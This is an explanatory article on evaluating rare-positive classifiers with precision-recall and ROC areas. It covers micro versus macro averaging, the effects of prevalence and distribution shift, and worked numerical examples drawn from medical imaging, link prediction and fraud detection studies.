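# Precision-recall area with micro or macro averaging: evaluating classifiers on rare positives under distribution shift

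## What do precision-recall area, micro averaging and macro averaging measure?

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how well a classifier ranks the items it should find above all others. Researchers use it mostly when those items are rare, such as early tumours in screening images or harmful messages among harmless ones. When a classifier detects several classes, or works across several groups such as hospitals or languages, researchers commonly calculate a single figure in one of two ways. Micro averaging pools all the scores into one ranking and computes one area. Macro averaging computes an area for each class or group and takes the unweighted mean. The two methods can rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders, and both results can change when the test data differ from the training data.

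*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes RARE25, a challenge in which 11 teams built detectors for early neoplasia (precancerous or cancerous growth) in endoscope images of patients with Barrett's oesophagus. This change in the lining of the lower gullet raises the risk of cancer, though well under 1% of patients progress to cancer in a year. Only 158 of the 3,095 images in the public training set showed neoplasia.

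### Scores, errors and curves

A detector of this kind gives each example a score, and a higher score means a stronger suspicion. Someone then picks a threshold, and the system flags every example that scores at or above it. A flagged example that is truly positive is a true positive (TP), and a flagged negative is a false positive (FP). Below the threshold lie the false negatives (FN), which are the positives that the detector missed, and the true negatives (TN). Prevalence is the share of all test examples that are truly positive. The curves need three more ratios:

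- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged examples that are positive. Medical papers call it positive predictive value.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of positives that the detector flags, also called sensitivity.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of negatives that the detector flags by mistake.

Recall is calculated only from the positives and the false positive rate only from the negatives. Precision is calculated from both, so it depends on how many of each the test set contains. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, illustrate this with two test sets of 20 examples. One has 10 positives, and the classifier finds 6 of them while wrongly flagging 4 of the 10 negatives. The other has 5 positives, and the classifier finds 3 while wrongly flagging 6 of the 15 negatives. Both sets give a recall of 0.6,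 a false positive rate of 0.4 and an accuracy of 0.6, but precision falls from 0.6 in the first to 0.33 in the second.

The operating point is the threshold in use, together with the precision, recall and number of alerts it yields. Lowering the threshold from the highest score to the lowest traces a curve of possible operating points. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and the precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Lowering the threshold never reduces recall. Precision can rise or fall, as scikit-learn's guide *Precision-Recall* notes, because the newly flagged examples may be mostly true positives or mostly false positives.

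The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024). This definition does not depend on prevalence. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) has no equally simple interpretation, and it is easiest to understand by computing an example.

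### Average precision by hand

The usual estimate of AUPRC is average precision (AP). scikit-learn's *average_precision_score* gives the formula as

AP = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

where Pₙ and Rₙ are the precision and recall at the n-th threshold, counting down from the highest score. Recall rises only when the threshold passes a positive. If there are m positives and no tied scores, it rises by 1/m each time, and the sum becomes the mean, over all positives, of the precision at each positive's rank. (Other estimators of the area exist, and they can give somewhat different values on the same data.)

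Take six examples, two of them positive, in order of score:

| Rank | Score | Truth | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | positive | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | negative | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.70 | negative | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.55 | negative | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.40 | positive | 2/5 = 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
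| 6 | 0.10 | negative | 2/6 = 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The positives are at ranks 1 and 5, where precision is 1.00 and 0.40, so AP = (1.00 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.70. AP leaves out precision at the other ranks because recall does not change there. AUROC is the fraction of positive-negative pairs in which the positive scores higher. Two positives and four negatives make eight pairs. The top positive outscores all four negatives and the lower one outscores one, so AUROC = 5/8 = 0.625.

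McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that both areas are averages over the positives. AUROC is 1 minus the mean false positive rate at the positives' scores, here 1 − (0.00 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.625 again. The false positive rate at a positive's score is the share of negatives ranked above it. AP instead averages the precision at each positive, which is the share of the list down to that point that is positive.

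### What guessing would score

AUROC and AP are hard to interpret without knowing what a random ranking would score. A random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5 at any prevalence. Its AP is close to the prevalence, because the share of positives is about the same at every depth of the list. Saito and Rehmsmeier give a chance level of 0.09 for one positive to every ten negatives. *Match Cutting* (2022), a paper on finding smooth transitions between film shots, reports simulations in which random scores on 10,000 candidates give a mean AP of 0.2 at a prevalence of 0.2, and 0.8 at a prevalence of 0.8.

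"Close to" matters in short lists. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, derive the exact expectation. For a complete ranking of N examples with m positives, their result simplifies to

expected AP = (m − 1)/(N − 1) + (N − m)/(N − 1) × H/N

where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. The second term is a bonus for luck near the top of the list, and it shrinks as the list grows. For the six examples above, chance comes to 0.53, although the prevalence is only 0.33, so an AP of 0.70 is less impressive than it looks. A single positive among 100 examples gives an expected AP of 0.052, five times the prevalence. With 100 positives among 10,000 the figure is 0.011, and prevalence is a perfectly good stand-in.

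### Several classes or several groups

Many detectors score each example for more than one class. Suppose the six examples are chest X-rays, the table shows their scores for pneumonia, and the same model also scores each image for a collapsed lung. The only image that shows a collapsed lung scores 0.60, and the other five score 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. The positive ranks first, so the AP for this class is 1.00.

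scikit-learn offers three ways to combine the classes, and here they give three different results.

- Macro AP is the unweighted mean of the separate APs: (0.70 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.85.
- Support-weighted AP weights each class by its number of positives: (2 × 0.70 + 1 × 1.00) / 3 = 0.80.
- Micro AP treats every pairing of an image with a class as one example and ranks all twelve scores together. The three positives land at ranks 1, 4 and 6, with precision 1, 2/4 and 3/6, and the mean is 0.67.

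The micro figure is lowest because the collapsed-lung image, first in its own list, ranks below two pneumonia negatives that scored 0.80 and 0.70 in the pooled list. If the model had given that image 0.90 instead of 0.60, the ranking within each class would be the same and macro AP would still be 0.85, but micro AP would rise to 0.83. Unlike macro AP, micro AP therefore rewards score comparability, which means that the same score corresponds to about the same chance of being positive in every class or group.

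Macro averaging weights all classes equally, so a class with three positives counts as much as one with three thousand. Micro averaging counts every positive once, so most of the terms in the average come from common classes. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, warn that the most prevalent classes can dominate micro-averaged metrics and hide weak performance on the rest.

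The terms "micro" and "macro" can be confusing because they also apply to precision and recall at a single operating point. sklearn-evaluation's *Micro and Macro Averaging*, a software tutorial, uses 60 test examples in three classes of 42, 7 and 11. Adding up the counts of right and wrong decisions across classes gives a micro precision of 0.78, while averaging the three classes' precisions gives a macro precision of about 0.70. Neither calculation depends directly on whether scores are comparable across classes, because both start from decisions the classifier has already made. Micro AP, by contrast, starts from the raw scores and applies one common threshold to all classes at every step.

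Averages can also run over groups, such as hospitals, languages or domains. Each example belongs to just one group, so it enters the pool once, whereas an X-ray with two labels enters twice. An ordinary AP over a test set from several hospitals is therefore already a micro AP over hospitals. McDermott and colleagues study this situation with simulated data from two subgroups, in which 5% and 1% of the examples are positive, and a single AUPRC is computed over both.

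### Testing on unfamiliar data

The data a classifier is used on usually differ from its training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) evaluation, in the main sense used here, tests an ordinary classifier on data that differ in a known way. The question stays the same, such as whether an image shows neoplasia, but the images come from new places. Medical researchers have long called a version of this external validation, which Van Calster and colleagues define as testing on people from a different location, time period or setting. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, point out that data from several medical centres can support a claim about new centres only if the evaluation holds whole centres out of training.

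The phrase is also commonly used in OOD detection, where the positive is an unfamiliar example, one that does not belong with the training data. In a typical experiment from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard method, which measures how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal features, separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Precision and recall have their usual formulas in such a test, but "prevalence" means the share of unfamiliar inputs, and whoever assembles the benchmark sets it.

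Researchers do not agree on which inputs an OOD detector should catch. *COOkeD* (2025) counts only new classes as OOD and treats familiar classes in unfamiliar lighting or style as inputs the classifier should handle. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) also counts some altered images of familiar classes, because an artefact can make the original question impossible to answer, but it acknowledges that the boundary has no universal definition. A blurred X-ray may therefore be a hard test case for the classifier in one study and a positive in another, so it is worth checking how each study defines OOD before comparing their results.

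For an ordinary classifier, it matters most whether a shift changes the share of positives or what the examples look like. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia model built in August from X-rays of which 0.1% show the disease. In January an outbreak makes pneumonia far more common, but an infected lung looks the same as before. In this kind of shift, called prevalence shift or, in their paper, label shift, the share of positives changes while positives and negatives each keep their usual appearance. At a given threshold, the model therefore flags the same fraction of each as before, apart from sampling noise, so the ROC curve should stay the same while precision and AP change.

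In their definition, covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs that leaves the chance of disease given a particular input the same. It can alter prevalence as a side effect, for instance if a clinic starts to receive more patients with suspicious findings. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, use the term for changes in image characteristics, such as those due to new scanners, new acquisition protocols or different patient demographics. They add a mixed category for data in which appearance and prevalence change together, which probably happens at most new hospitals.

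RARE25 contains changes in both prevalence and appearance. About 12% of the images in its full test set showed neoplasia, and the best AUPRC was 0.822. The organisers then redrew the positives to leave one for every hundred negatives, and the best median AUPRC fell to 0.532, against a chance level of about 0.01. The negatives were the same and the positives came from the same pool, so the drop reflects prevalence. Another comparison from the challenge suggests an effect of appearance. Jaspers and colleagues report that one team's model averaged an AUROC of 0.946 in cross-validation on the training images, which came from two Dutch centres, and 0.771 on a separate development set. A change in prevalence alone should not affect AUROC, and they attribute the drop to the difficulty of generalising across imaging conditions and centres.

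## Is precision-recall area better than ROC area when positives are rare?

Many machine-learning papers recommend AUPRC over AUROC when positives are rare, most of them because even a tiny false positive rate can produce many false alerts when negatives are plentiful.

Suppose a detector finds 90 of the 100 diseased patients in a group of 10,000 and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 healthy ones. This operating point is close to the ideal top left corner of the ROC plot, but 2% of 9,900 is 198 false alerts, so only 31% of the flagged patients are ill. Differences between detectors can also look misleadingly small. A second detector with the same recall and half the false positive rate is only 0.01 further left on the ROC plot, yet it produces 99 fewer false alerts and raises precision to 48%.

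For this reason, the guide *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* says the precision-recall curve is often more informative on skewed data. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) similarly notes that AUROC depends on rates and does not reflect absolute error counts. *MedMimic* (2025), a paper on diagnosing fevers of unknown origin, makes the opposite choice and adopts AUROC as its main metric because it is robust to skewed classes. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which presents a method for imbalanced classification, warns that AUROC can mislead under severe imbalance. Both positions stem from the fact that AUROC does not change with prevalence, which helps when comparing results across hospitals but not when estimating how many alerts will be false.

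### What the early papers claimed

Much of the preference for precision-recall analysis goes back to *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006), a short conference paper that plotted two algorithms on a highly skewed cancer detection dataset. The algorithms' ROC curves looked similar and fairly close to optimal, but their precision-recall curves showed a clear winner and a lot of room for improvement.

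They also proved that, on a fixed dataset, one detector's curve is at least as high as another's everywhere in ROC space if and only if the same holds in precision-recall space. At equal recall, two detectors have found the same number of true positives, so the one with fewer false positives has both the lower false positive rate and the higher precision. The two areas can therefore rank a pair of detectors in opposite orders only if their curves cross.

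Davis and Goadrich give an example of such a crossing, with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. The first ranking places over half of the positives near the very top and has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514. The second has a higher AUROC, 0.875, but an AUPRC of only 0.038. Positives scattered evenly through the top quarter of the negatives would give about the same figures as the second ranking. Someone with time to check only 20 cases would want the first ranking. The second overtakes it further down the list, so it could suit someone who has to find nearly every positive.

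Davis and Goadrich prefer precision-recall *curves* for highly skewed data, but they do not say that the *area* under that curve should replace AUROC. They also warn that calculating the area by joining distant points with straight lines overstates performance. In one example, with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, this mistake turns an area of 0.031 into 0.50.

Saito and Rehmsmeier come closer to the popular claim. Their 2015 paper is mostly about plots and covers only the evaluation of a finished model, not the choice between candidate models during training. But they also describe the precision-recall area as "likewise effective in multiple-classifier comparisons", and they use it to compare classifiers. ROC analysis was more common at the time, contrary to today's advice. Of 33 studies they examined that trained classifiers on large imbalanced datasets, 22 used ROC analysis and four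 used precision-recall analysis.

To see what switching from ROC to precision-recall would change, they retested five tools for finding the genes of microRNAs, short molecules that help regulate other genes. The first test set had 819 positives and 11,060 negatives. The second, from a worm's genome, had 111 positives and 13,444 negatives.

| Tool | AUPRC, first set | AUROC, first set | AUPRC, second set | AUROC, second set |
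|---|---|---|---|---|
| miPred | 0.976 | 0.991 | 0.024 | 0.707 |
| MiRFinder | 0.945 | 0.992 | 0.106 | 0.772 |
| ProMiR | 0.801 | 0.974 | 0.035 | 0.711 |
| RNAfold | 0.670 | 0.964 | 0.015 | 0.706 |
| RNAmicro | 0.559 | 0.858 | 0.054 | 0.886 |

On each set, AUROC and AUPRC give the same order for nine of the ten possible pairs of the five tools. The exception is the top two, so the best tool depends on which area is used. On the first set, these two differ by only 0.001 in AUROC, which Saito and Rehmsmeier consider too small to matter in practice. The conflict is more serious on the second set, where RNAmicro leads by 0.114 in AUROC but MiRFinder's AUPRC is about twice as high.

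The second set also shows a good reason to report AUPRC. The tool's AUROC of 0.886 sounds respectable, but its AUPRC of 0.054, though above the chance level of about 0.008, makes it obvious that most of its alerts would be false at most recall levels. This does not settle which of the two tools is better.

### Where each area puts its weight

McDermott and colleagues argue that class imbalance is the wrong basis for choosing between the areas. Their Theorem 1 writes both in terms of the false positive rate (FPR):

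AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − P(negative) × E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

Here t is the score of a randomly chosen positive, and E is the average over all positives. P(negative) is the share of negatives in the data. P(score > t) is the share of all examples the detector would flag at threshold t, which the paper calls the firing rate.

The second formula comes from Bayes' rule. False positives make up P(negative) × FPR of all examples. Dividing this by the share of examples flagged gives the fraction of alerts that are false, and precision is 1 minus that fraction. In the six-example table in the previous section, a threshold at the lower positive's score gives a false positive rate of 0.75 and flags five of the six examples. The fraction of alerts that are false is therefore (4/6 × 0.75) / (5/6) = 0.6, so precision is 0.4, as in the table.

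ROC area and AUPRC both average the false positive rate over thresholds set at the positives' scores, but AUPRC first divides the rate by the share of examples flagged. This multiplies the rate by 100 when the threshold flags 1% of examples, but by only 2 when it flags half. False positives near the top of the ranking therefore count for much more in AUPRC.

Theorem 2 applies this to individual errors. McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a negative that ranks immediately above a positive, and correcting the mistake means swapping the two. Take five examples, ranked from highest score to lowest:

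negative, positive, negative, negative, positive

There are two mistakes, one at ranks 1 and 2 and the other at ranks 4 and 5. The results of correcting each are:

| Ranking | AUROC | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Top pair corrected | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Bottom pair corrected | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Either swap puts one more of the six positive-negative pairs in the right order, so AUROC rises by 1/6. AP rises by 0.25 for the top swap, which raises precision at the top positive from 1/2 to 1, but by only 0.05 for the bottom swap, which raises precision at the bottom positive from 2/5 to 2/4.

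Correcting the higher of two mistakes usually raises AP more, although the theorem states that it always does. Consider a list with, from the top, four negatives, two positives, a negative and a positive. Correcting the upper mistake gives an AP of 0.319, and correcting the lower one gives 0.321. The published proof holds the share of items flagged fixed, but the swap moves the positive up one place and so shrinks that share. In an exact calculation, the precision at that positive rises by its old value divided by one less than the positive's old rank. Precision usually falls down the list, so correcting the upper mistake usually adds more. An exception requires precision to be higher at the lower mistake, as it is here, where it rises from 0.20 to 0.375.

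AUPRC can be higher for a detector that ranks positives well at the top of the list, even when the classes are balanced. In one of Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulations, two detectors had the same AUROC of 0.8, but one placed more of its positives at the very top. That detector had the higher AUPRC both with ten negatives per positive and with equal numbers of each.

Prevalence still affects how strong the preference is. Suppose one threshold flags half the positives and 1% of the negatives, while another flags 95% of the positives and half the negatives. On balanced data, AUPRC gives the false positive rate about 3 times as much weight at the first threshold as at the second. With one positive per hundred examples, it gives about 34 times as much. Rarity therefore makes the choice of area matter more, because it widens the difference between how the two areas weight false positives, though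 McDermott and colleagues are right that rarity alone does not determine which errors matter most.

### How the claim spread

McDermott and colleagues also investigated the origin of the popular claim that AUPRC is better than AUROC under class imbalance. They searched more than 1.5 million papers, using a manual search and an automated one aided by language models, and found 424 publications that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. The most common wrong attribution was to Davis and Goadrich, who were cited 144 times as a source for the claim.

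People often argue for precision-recall area on the grounds that AUROC looks misleadingly high on imbalanced data. McDermott and colleagues accept that this can be a problem for communication, but point out that it doesn't matter when comparing models. A detector with an AUROC of 0.992 still ranks above one with 0.991, even though both numbers look high. This is a fair reply to part of the opening example. The rival with half the false positive rate is only slightly further left on the ROC plot, but it has the higher AUROC if the curves are otherwise the same. The small difference is a problem only when the other detector has a larger advantage elsewhere on the curve.

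Zhou (2022), in *Discriminating abilities of threshold-free evaluation metrics in link prediction*, built a toy model with adjustable noise to measure how well metrics distinguish between algorithms, and found AUROC slightly better at this than AUPRC. The result comes only from a toy model, but it counts against the idea that AUROC is too insensitive to be useful.

Direct replies to McDermott and colleagues are hard to find in the literature of 2025 and 2026, and the older view remains common. *VAE-Inf* credits Saito and Rehmsmeier with demonstrating that AUPRC is more informative than AUROC, a stronger claim about the areas than their 2015 paper makes. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) trains classifiers to find abnormalities in three-dimensional scans and selects the one with the highest AUPRC on validation data, because many abnormalities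 are rare. The paper says that a higher AUPRC indicates strong precision even at high recall, but that does not follow. In Davis and Goadrich's example, the first ranking has an AUPRC of 0.514 and the second 0.038 because of the positives the first places near the top, yet the first does worse at high recall.

### Choosing between the areas

McDermott and colleagues replace the rule about imbalance with advice for four situations:

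- For comparing models with no particular use in mind, they recommend AUROC, because nobody yet knows which errors will be costly.
- Where missed positives are very costly, as in early cancer screening, they again recommend AUROC. The threshold will be low, so mistakes among the highest scores will not change who is missed.
- For sharing scarce resources fairly among groups, they recommend AUROC as well, since they show that AUPRC can favour groups with higher prevalence.
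- Where false positives are very costly and fairness between groups is not a concern, they recommend AUPRC. Their example is choosing a few candidate molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

This advice is about which number should guide decisions such as model selection. Authors who follow it can still report both areas and the curves.

The last situation may be fairly common. A fraud team that can investigate 50 transactions a day is in much the same position as the chemists. It will never see the transaction ranked 5,000th, so improving the order that far down doesn't help it. Many detectors of rare events feed a similar review queue, and their users have good reason to give more weight to the top of the ranking. But that reason is their limited capacity for review, and it would apply equally if positives were common.

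The screening advice is less convincing. AUPRC emphasises the wrong end of the list when the aim is to miss almost nobody, but AUROC weights all mistakes equally, including those among the highest scores that McDermott and colleagues call irrelevant here. If a screening service must find 95% of cases, the number to compare is the false positive rate at 95% recall, for which AUROC is only a substitute, though a better one than AUPRC.

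Neither area fits every user's requirements. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) considers users who must find as many positives as possible while keeping the share of false alerts below a limit. It rejects AUROC for the usual reason, that a small false positive rate can hide many false detections. It also rejects AUPRC, which measures how small the share of false alerts can be at a required level of recall. The paper instead defines its own area, based on the highest recall achievable at a permitted share of false alerts.

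The first recommendation also has a problem, because it relies on AUROC being impartial. AUROC weights every positive-negative pair equally, which is itself a choice of weights. With 100 positives and 9,900 negatives, most of the 990,000 pairs involve a negative that nobody would consider flagging.

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) describe the implicit weighting differently in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*. They show that if the scores are calibrated, so that 30% of examples with a score of 0.3 are positive, for instance, AUROC amounts to accuracy averaged over a range of prevalences. To compute this average, one reweights the test set so that positives and negatives count equally, and adjusts the scores to match. One then draws a score t from the reweighted set, uses it as the threshold, and measures accuracy as if the prevalence were 1 − t. The average over many draws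 gives AUROC.

The model's own scores therefore determine the range of prevalences, and the evaluator cannot choose it. Flores and colleagues object that two models trained on the same data can have different score distributions, in which case AUROC averages their accuracy over different imaginary populations. A hospital that expects a prevalence between 1% and 3% cannot restrict AUROC to that range. Flores and colleagues also criticise both areas for ignoring calibration, since each depends only on the order of the scores.

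*Progresses and Challenges in Link Prediction* (2021) questions an older version of this objection, by the statistician David Hand, which holds that AUROC implies different misclassification costs for different classifiers. The paper calls the criticism deep but possibly unfair, because AUROC measures relative ranks and was never meant to measure costs. This seems a reasonable defence of what AUROC means, since the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative is a clear quantity. It is a weaker defence of using AUROC to choose a model for a job where some errors matter more than others. AUROC remains a sensible default when the job is unknown, provided users remember that it weights all positive-negative pairs equally and that some pairs may matter more in a particular use.

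### How often the two areas disagree

Most of the systematic evidence comes from link prediction, the task of predicting which connections in a network are missing from the data or will form later, such as which scientists will write a paper together. Positives are rare because almost all possible pairs remain unconnected.

Kalyani I, Mathi and Sett (2025), in *Evaluating link prediction*, ran 58 methods on 24 datasets drawn from 15 networks, including email exchanges, protein interactions and a power grid. They used Kendall's tau to compare the methods' rankings by AUROC and AUPRC. With no ties, tau is the share of method pairs in the same order under both metrics minus the share in opposite orders, so 1 means complete agreement and 0 means that half the pairs are reversed.

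When the test sets had ten negatives per positive and included only pairs of nodes two steps apart in the network, tau ranged from 0.48 to 0.91, meaning that between 26% and 5% of method pairs were in opposite order. The median over the 24 datasets was 0.79, or about one pair in ten in opposite order. When the test sets had equal numbers of positives and negatives, the median was about 0.85, and agreement was higher on every dataset. So imbalance increases disagreement, though modestly here.

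For nodes three steps apart, tau ranged from 0.17 to 0.84 at the same ten-to-one ratio. The lowest value came from a dataset with only 36 such positives, so it may partly reflect noise.

Kalyani I and colleagues also measured precision among the top-ranked predictions, taking half as many predictions as there were positives. On the imbalanced two-step data, the tau between this precision and AUROC ranged from about zero, on the power grid, to 0.80. AUROC can therefore be a poor guide for choosing a method when someone will act only on the first few predictions.

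They recommend AUPRC as the first choice for a single summary number on imbalanced test sets. Their correlations alone do not justify this, since two metrics can disagree without either being wrong. Their result for the top of the list supports it better, and applies to users who care about the top, such as operators of recommender systems.

Other studies of link prediction differ on how often metrics rank algorithms differently. *Progresses and Challenges in Link Prediction* mentions a then unpublished study in which the two areas ordered algorithms differently in about a third of pairwise comparisons. Bi, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistency among evaluation metrics in link prediction*, tested 25 algorithms on hundreds of real networks and found that different metrics can produce remarkably different rankings. But *Rethinking Sampling Strategy in Link Prediction* (2026) found consistent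 trends across datasets for AUROC, AUPRC and a third ranking metric, so it reports only AUROC in its main text.

These results are compatible, because whether the two areas disagree depends on which methods are compared. If one method is better at every level of recall, it will have the larger area under both curves. The two areas are much more likely to rank methods differently when the methods have similar overall quality but succeed in different parts of the list. Plotting the curves shows which case applies, and if they do not cross, there is no need to choose between the areas.

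Where the curves cross, Bi and colleagues advise using at least two metrics: AUROC and another, such as AUPRC. *Progresses and Challenges in Link Prediction* proposes the stricter rule that one algorithm counts as better on a network only if it clearly wins on both areas. That is a sensible standard for general claims about methods, but it would leave the two top microRNA tools unranked on the worm genome. A laboratory choosing between them would still need to decide how many candidates it can test.

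## What happens to AP when the test data have a different share of positives?

Because precision depends on prevalence, AP usually falls when positives become rarer, even if the classifier separates positives from negatives exactly as well as before. In a test set with prevalence π, a threshold with recall R and false positive rate F flags a share πR of all examples correctly and a share (1 − π)F by mistake, so

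precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Take a detector that flags 80% of positives and 5% of negatives:

| Prevalence | True alerts per 100,000 examples | False alerts per 100,000 examples | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 2,500 | 0.94 |
| 2% | 1,600 | 4,900 | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 0.016 |

The calculation is simpler in odds. The odds that an alert is true equal the odds that a random example is positive times R/F, which is 16 here. At 2% prevalence, odds of 1 to 49 become 16 to 49. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, precision is 94.4% in a balanced group of patients, or odds of 17 to 1. With 19 times as many negatives, the odds fall to 17 to 19 and precision falls to 47.2%.

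*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) points out that accuracy and the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) also change with prevalence, although they are among the most widely used metrics in medical image analysis.

### A detector moved to a new pool

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured such a fall in precision on real data. Their detector scans the price of US stock-index futures for sudden moves and treats each one as a sign of an official economic announcement. A separate list of real announcements let them check every detection. They ran the detector on three pools of candidate dates:

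| Candidate dates | Prevalence | Detections | False detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting calendar | 1.00 | 126 | 0 | 1.00 |
| First Friday of each month | 0.82 | 122 | 11 | 0.91 |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month | 0.105 | 596 | 487 | 0.18 |

The mean precision in the first two pools gives an estimate of 0.955 for the last pool, and the prevalence formula gives 0.177. The true precision there was 0.183.

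However, Huang and colleagues used the recall from the last pool itself, about 0.66, which nobody would know before labelling that pool. With the recall of 0.90 from the Federal Reserve calendar, the formula would have given about 0.23, which is still far closer to the actual value than 0.955.

The Federal Reserve calendar contains no negatives, so it can't be used to measure the false positive rate. In a simulation, Huang and colleagues compared two detectors with false positive rates of 0.361 and 0.0027. Both would have perfect precision on a pool containing only positives, but at 2% prevalence their precision was 0.053 and 0.882, respectively.

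### The same ranking with more negatives

AP can fall when the share of positives falls, even if AUROC stays the same. Suppose a classifier ranks three examples in the order positive, negative, positive. Precision at the two positives is 1 and 2/3, so AP is 0.83. If ten negatives with the same score replace the one negative, the lower positive drops to rank 12, where precision is 2/12, and AP falls to 0.58. AUROC is 0.5 in both cases because the top positive outscores every negative and the lower one outscores none.

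A natural correction is to compare AP with its chance level, which is roughly the prevalence. The table makes this comparison for the small example and for two published demonstrations, one from Baygin and colleagues and one from *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026). Each pair of rows uses the same score distributions.

| Example | Prevalence | AP | AP minus prevalence | AP divided by prevalence |
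|---|---|---|---|---|
| One negative | 67% | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Ten negatives | 17% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 3.5 |
| Baygin and colleagues | 50% | 0.918 | 0.418 | 1.8 |
| Baygin and colleagues | 5% | 0.463 | 0.413 | 9.3 |
| *Performance metrics in machine learning* | 50% | 0.884 | 0.384 | 1.8 |
| *Performance metrics in machine learning* | 1% | 0.354 | 0.344 | 35 |

The margin above chance rises in the small example, barely changes in the next and falls in the last, although the classifier is the same within each pair. (The exact chance levels in the small example are higher, at 0.81 and 0.33, but the margin still rises.) Dividing by prevalence makes the classifier seem to improve every time.

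No single subtraction can correct AP for a change in prevalence, because prevalence affects the two ends of the precision-recall curve differently. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) explains that the curve always ends at a precision equal to the prevalence. Its starting point depends on prevalence and on how many positives and negatives have extremely high scores. A lower AP on a new test set therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model is worse, nor does a similar margin above chance show that it is equally good.

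### Prevalence can change which model wins

Suppose two models rank the same two positives and four negatives:

- Model P: positive, negative, negative, negative, negative, positive
- Model Q: negative, positive, positive, negative, negative, negative

At a prevalence of 33%, P's AP is (1 + 2/6) / 2 = 0.67 and Q's is (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58, so P scores higher.

If each negative now counts as a tenth of an example, prevalence rises to 2/2.4, or 83%. Precision at P's lower positive becomes 2/2.4 = 0.83, and P's AP is 0.92. Precision at Q's positives becomes 1/1.1 = 0.91 and 2/2.1 = 0.95, and Q's AP is 0.93. Q now has the higher AP, and the order switches at a prevalence of about 58%.

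The negative at the top of Q's list lowers Q's AP a lot when negatives are common but only a little when they are rare. P's low-ranked second positive then matters more. AUROC is 0.5 for P and 0.75 for Q at any prevalence.

Changing the prevalence alone doesn't move two models' ROC curves, so by Davis and Goadrich's theorem, it can reverse their AP ranking only if those curves cross.

### Recomputing AP at a reference prevalence

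The most direct remedy is to calculate AP as if every test set had the same prevalence. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, do this by changing the weight of false positives. If the test set has prevalence π and the chosen reference is π₀, each false positive counts as

w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

and precision becomes TP / (TP + w × FP). Averaging this precision over all the positives gives prevalence-standardised AP. (Siblini and colleagues call such metrics "calibrated", but they do not require calibrated scores.)

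In the list with ten negatives, π is 1/6. If we set the reference prevalence to 2/3, as in the original three examples, w is 0.1. The ten negatives then count as one, so precision at the lower positive is 2 / (2 + 0.1 × 10) = 0.67, and AP returns to 0.83.

An older method randomly removes examples until the test set has the desired prevalence, then averages the results over many draws. On credit card data with 0.17% fraud, Siblini and colleagues found that their formula gave very similar values to this method. The formula also needs no random draws and uses every example.

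The choice of reference prevalence determines how much false positives lower the score. Siblini and colleagues suggest using the historical average to monitor a system over time, and the lowest prevalence expected in use to check a worst case. A supplier and a client could also agree on a reference in advance, so that a sudden change in the amount of fraud doesn't affect whether the supplier has met its target.

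Standardising to a reference prevalence of 50% can change which model scores highest. Siblini and colleagues compared how metrics ranked 30 models on each of 614 problems. On the four problems with a prevalence below 1%, precision-based metrics standardised to 50% produced rankings closer to AUROC's than to those of their own unstandardised versions. Using 50% therefore removes much of the extra weight AP puts on false positives, which may have been the reason for choosing it.

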